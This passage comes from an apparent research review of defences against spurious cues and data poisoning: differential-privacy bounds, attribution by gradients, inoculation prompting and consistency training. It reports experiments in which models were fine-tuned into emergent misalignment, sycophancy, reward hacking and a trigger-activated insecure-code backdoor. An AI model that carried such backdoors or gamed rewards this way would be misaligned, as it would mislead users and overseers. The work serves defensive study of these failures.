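For k examples, the factor becomes e^(kε). Suppose ε is 1 and a network trained without any marked digits has a 1% chance of linking the mark to zero. One marked digit can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and three can raise it to at most 20%. With five, the bound exceeds 100%, so it no longer limits the chance. Reducing ε to 0.1 keeps the bound for ten examples at 2.7%, but it requires much more noise. Even then, the bound for 250 documents exceeds 100%.

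Yang and colleagues warn that this guarantee lowers accuracy. By definition, the guarantee applies to every small set of examples, right or wrong, so a model that can't learn a false link from three documents also can't reliably learn a true fact from three documents.

### Training on many misleading cues

If a model could learn to ignore misleading cues in general, nobody would need to find each one. Yang and colleagues tested this with the SpuriVerse benchmark, which contains the 124 cases where objects or backgrounds misled image-and-text models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 (11 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) on most of the cases and tested them on the others, so the cues in the test were new. Each pair of figures gives accuracy on pictures with new misleading cues, then on ordinary pictures.

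| Fine-tuning data | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6%, 73.4% | 35.2%, 81.2% |
| Ordinary pictures | 48.8%, 71.2% | 34.4%, 79.8% |
| Original misleading pictures | 59.2%, 66.5% | 45.6%, 81.4% |
| Generated misleading pictures | 80.0%, 56.8% | 78.4%, 67.2% |
| Generated misleading and ordinary pictures | 71.2%, 64.7% | 64.8%, 74.5% |

Training on the generated pictures produced the large gains, but it also lowered Qwen's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 14 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that the models' accuracy on ordinary pictures depends partly on shortcuts.

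Another possible explanation is that the model learned to avoid the obvious answer, which would let it score well on the misleading training pictures because the answer the cue suggests is always wrong there. That rule would help with new misleading cues but do harm on ordinary pictures, where the obvious answer is usually right. Mixing in ordinary pictures recovered part of the loss, which fits both explanations. The test set is also small, with only about 25 of the original pictures.

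A prompt that warned models about misleading features had a smaller drawback but also helped less. It raised GPT-4o's accuracy on misleading pictures from 16% to 42%, about what guessing would achieve, and lowered its accuracy on ordinary pictures by 2 points. Asking the model to reason step by step helped even less.

These cues are mostly ordinary associations, such as umbrellas with rain or ski poles with skiing. The results don't show whether such training would help a model resist a link between a rare name and an answer.

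### Tracing an output to its training examples

When a developer has noticed a bad output but doesn't know the cause, training-data attribution can help find it. One basic method compares gradients. A small training step on example z changes the loss on a chosen output t by approximately

−learning rate × (gradient of the loss on z) · (gradient of the loss on t).

The dot product multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. If the total is large and positive, training on z made the output more likely. In the one-weight model, an example without the cue has a gradient of zero, so the method would pick out exactly the examples that contain the cue. In a transformer, unrelated examples can also get high scores because cues share weights.

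The method takes a lot of computation, because the developer has to calculate or approximate a gradient for every training example. It also needs a bad output to start from, so it can only help explain faults that someone has already noticed. Searching the data directly can be enough if the cue is visible, as Murray and colleagues showed when they traced Tülu 3's errors to features of its fine-tuning datasets.

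Finding the examples doesn't repair the model. For example, the attempts to remove the marked digits' influence after training failed. Yang and colleagues recommend that developers of deletion methods check whether their methods remove rare correlations. Retraining from the start without the examples would remove their influence, but this is extremely expensive for a large language model.

### Naming the unwanted behaviour during training

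In inoculation prompting, the developer adds to the training prompts an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, leaves the answers unchanged, and removes the instruction when the model is in use. The developer needs to know which behaviour to avoid, but doesn't always need to know which cue causes it.

The one-weight rule gives a rough explanation. If the instruction raises the probability of the unwanted behaviour from 0.05 to 0.9, the error on a training example that shows this behaviour falls from 0.95 to 0.1, so the example changes the weights much less. The stepping-stone rewriting that reduced priming also made the training text less surprising. The model can also link whatever it does learn to the instruction, which is absent later.

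In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on restaurant reviews. They selected training data in which reviews that mention ambiance have a sentiment score of 3 or 4 out of 4 and all others have a score of 0 to 2, then reversed this link in the test data. An instruction to give higher scores to reviews that mention ambiance recovered most of the accuracy that Llama 3 8B would otherwise have lost. Instructions about the wrong concept, such as food or shoe size, worked much less well.

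Wording also mattered in other tests. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with users' wrong answers in mathematics far more than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Wichers and colleagues suggest choosing the instruction that, before training, most strongly produces the unwanted behaviour. The correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later worked was 0.90 in the restaurant experiment, but only 0.57 in two other settings.

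This way of choosing an instruction isn't always possible. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that in experiments on emergent misalignment, instructions often failed to produce the unwanted behaviour, perhaps because the models refused harmful requests.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, tested whether the method can limit how broadly a model generalises a narrow association. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including one with insecure code, after adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The models still learned the narrow behaviour but became much less misaligned in general. But some prompts could still bring out the wider misalignment, including "You write insecure code", which the team had not used in training.

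The same team also tried the method on a backdoor, using a dataset of 6,000 insecure code examples with a trigger and 6,000 secure examples without it. They added an instruction to be malicious only when the user's prompt contains "an unusual token". This greatly weakened the backdoor, even though the instruction didn't name the trigger and the team didn't have to identify the poisoned examples. Instructions that didn't mention a trigger at all had little effect.

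This experiment comes closest to what a developer would need to counter an unknown cue. But the cue appeared in half of the training examples, so the result may not hold for 50 poisoned examples among 100,000. The developer would also have to suspect a backdoor and guess what it does.

The method needs no extra data and little extra computing power. When Wichers and colleagues added such instructions to clean data, performance on the tasks themselves did not drop significantly, though the model became worse at following instructions in one of two further tests.

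### Training a model to agree with itself

Consistency training rewards a model for giving similar answers when the wording or the method of producing the answer changes. It seems suited to removing shortcuts, since an irrelevant cue shouldn't change an answer. Most versions need no correct labels, but they can reward a model for giving the same wrong answer each time.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to behave badly in four ways, then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of these, the model generates answers, usually chooses or revises them, and then trains on the result. The other two train the model to respond the same way to a prompt with or without a misleading cue.

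Consistency training usually reduced emergent misalignment and reward hacking, in which a model satisfies the literal requirements of a test but defeats its purpose. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users' wrong answers, usually got worse and fell in only 25% of 174 runs. The smaller models had learned this behaviour from 10 passes over about 20 examples in which the users' answers were always right. Africa and Mani excluded runs where the behaviour did not appear, so 20 examples may not always have been enough.

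They also used the restaurant reviews in which ambiance predicts a high score. Across 173 runs of the five methods that train on generated answers, the model's reliance on ambiance fell in half of the runs and rose in the other half. This is unsurprising if the model's own answers already rely on ambiance, because the new training data then repeat the same correlation.

Of the two methods that use paired prompts, matching the model's answers reduced its reliance on ambiance in 70% of 20 runs, and matching its internal activity did so in 30%. Neither result differs significantly from chance. But in the experiment by Wichers and colleagues, an instruction that named ambiance undid most of the damage from the same kind of correlation.
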